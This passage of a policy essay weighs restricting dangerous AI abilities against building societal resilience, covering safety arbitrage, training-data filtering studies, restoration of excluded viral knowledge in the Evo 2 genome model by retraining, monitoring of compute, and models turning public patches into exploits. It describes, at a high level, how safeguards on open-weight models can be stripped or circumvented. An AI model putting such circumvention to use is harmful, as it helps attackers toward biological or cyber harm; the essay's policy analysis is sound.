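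The arrangement gives defenders abilities that most attackers lack, but only for as long as no equally capable model is available without safeguards. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this problem "safety arbitrage", in which people with bad intentions look for the least restrictive system. If nine companies guard their models perfectly and a tenth publishes an equally capable one without safeguards, an attacker will use the tenth company's model. The safeguards on the best closed models therefore protect the public from a dangerous ability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match it. Chan proposes that China and the United States agree on common safeguards against dangerous uses in chemistry, biology and hacking.

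Vetting also leaves out some of the organizations that most need protection. A large software company can easily show that it has a security team, but a school or small hospital may have nobody to apply for access. Schools and small hospitals can get an open-weight model without permission, though few have staff who could use it well.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A safeguard that only makes a model refuse requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and someone with the weights can often remove the safeguard with few resources. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. This is the main technical hope for making open-weight models safer.

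O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several fairly small language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models had much less knowledge of these threats and performed about as well on other subjects. The filtering also withstood much more retraining on the missing material than earlier safeguards had. But the models could still use the information if somebody supplied it along with a question. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't already have the dangerous documents, and less well if the model can find those documents online.

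Filtering can fail in specialized biological models for a similar reason, since others can train a published model on the kind of data its developers left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues partly restored the missing ability by training the published model further on viral data (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025).

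The access levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biological data are meant to close this gap. If the most dangerous new data never leave a secure facility, outsiders can't use them to retrain a model, though they can still use whatever is already public.

A capable model might also work out what its developers left out. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that this would be slow wherever discoveries require physical experiments. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always chose the most promising experiment needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, but 902 when each test took 100 times as long. This result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence doesn't shorten an experiment, which seems reasonable for growing a virus but not for testing a program. Filtering should therefore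 delay a model longer in biology than in computer security, where the model can test its guesses quickly.

### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour putting most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if people had neglected other defences. They also think nonproliferation can gain only a few months, which is consistent with the measured gaps.

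Kapoor and Narayanan are particularly wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. These restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, put the burden on companies instead of attackers, or bypass the normal democratic process. They expect such powers to grow. A government that wanted to prevent the spread of dangerous abilities would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. It might then demand similar powers over the next technology.

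Their main precedent is software that automatically searches for vulnerabilities. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the programs they were testing. The change was still painful, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. The precedent is encouraging for companies that can repair their own software, but less so for a power company that leaves flaws unfixed for years.

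Kapoor and Narayanan would focus biological defenses on the steps after someone has the information. Governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures work whether an attacker learned the method from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which AI abilities exist or how widely they have spread. They group adaptations by whether they make a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, prevent an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage when it succeeds. Against cyberattacks on a power grid, for example, governments could agree to prosecute attackers across borders, operators could use AI to strengthen their defences, and spare equipment and repair plans could bring the power back sooner. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan,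 they present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, without arguing that either should come first.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to relying on resilience is that nobody can recall published weights if the defences prove inadequate. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because copies could run on hardware too small to monitor. Even if a company shared the weights with only a few partners, it could hardly prove that none had made another copy.

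A dangerous model is a problem even before its developer publishes it, because training a large model produces many copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody has found a way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. A government that regretted allowing a model could order its deletion, but a rival government would have no way to check. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models.

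Barnett's plan illustrates Toner's warning about intrusiveness. Governments would limit the computing power used in training, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let foreign inspectors visit. To make the limit last for more than a few months, they would also have to restrict research on more efficient methods, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. For now, he recommends smaller steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, that would let governments adopt the full plan later.

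His argument about recall supports delaying publication better than it supports banning it forever. Nobody can take back a published model, whereas waiting keeps the choice open, so it is reasonable to hold back a dangerous model until people have tested the defences against it. But waiting doesn't stop training from getting cheaper, so the argument gives no reason to expect the ability to stay out of reach for decades.

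### Whether people have used the time

In computer security, defenders have used some of it. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in less than five months, which would have been much riskier if attackers had been using an equally capable model. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

That last step has become more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A cheap model lets more people attack this way, and faster. Software companies may need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which they can do without any restriction on AI.

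Governments have mostly issued warnings. Uren reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They blame a political system in which it is easier to impose a rule on a few AI companies than to fund and coordinate improvements in thousands of hospitals, schools and local agencies.

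The record is worse in biology. Toner judged that the buffer for models that can help beginners make known pathogens had already begun, citing a warning OpenAI published with its Deep Research tool in early 2025. Most of the defences in Esvelt's plan have still not been built.

Anthropic treated September's Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological threshold. AISI cautions that how far open-weight models trail in other fields can't be inferred from its cybersecurity results. But if the gap in biology is also seven months or less, a freely available model will match Opus 5.5 by April 2027. Few governments could supply respirators to all their essential workers by then. Requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would be quicker, since some already do.
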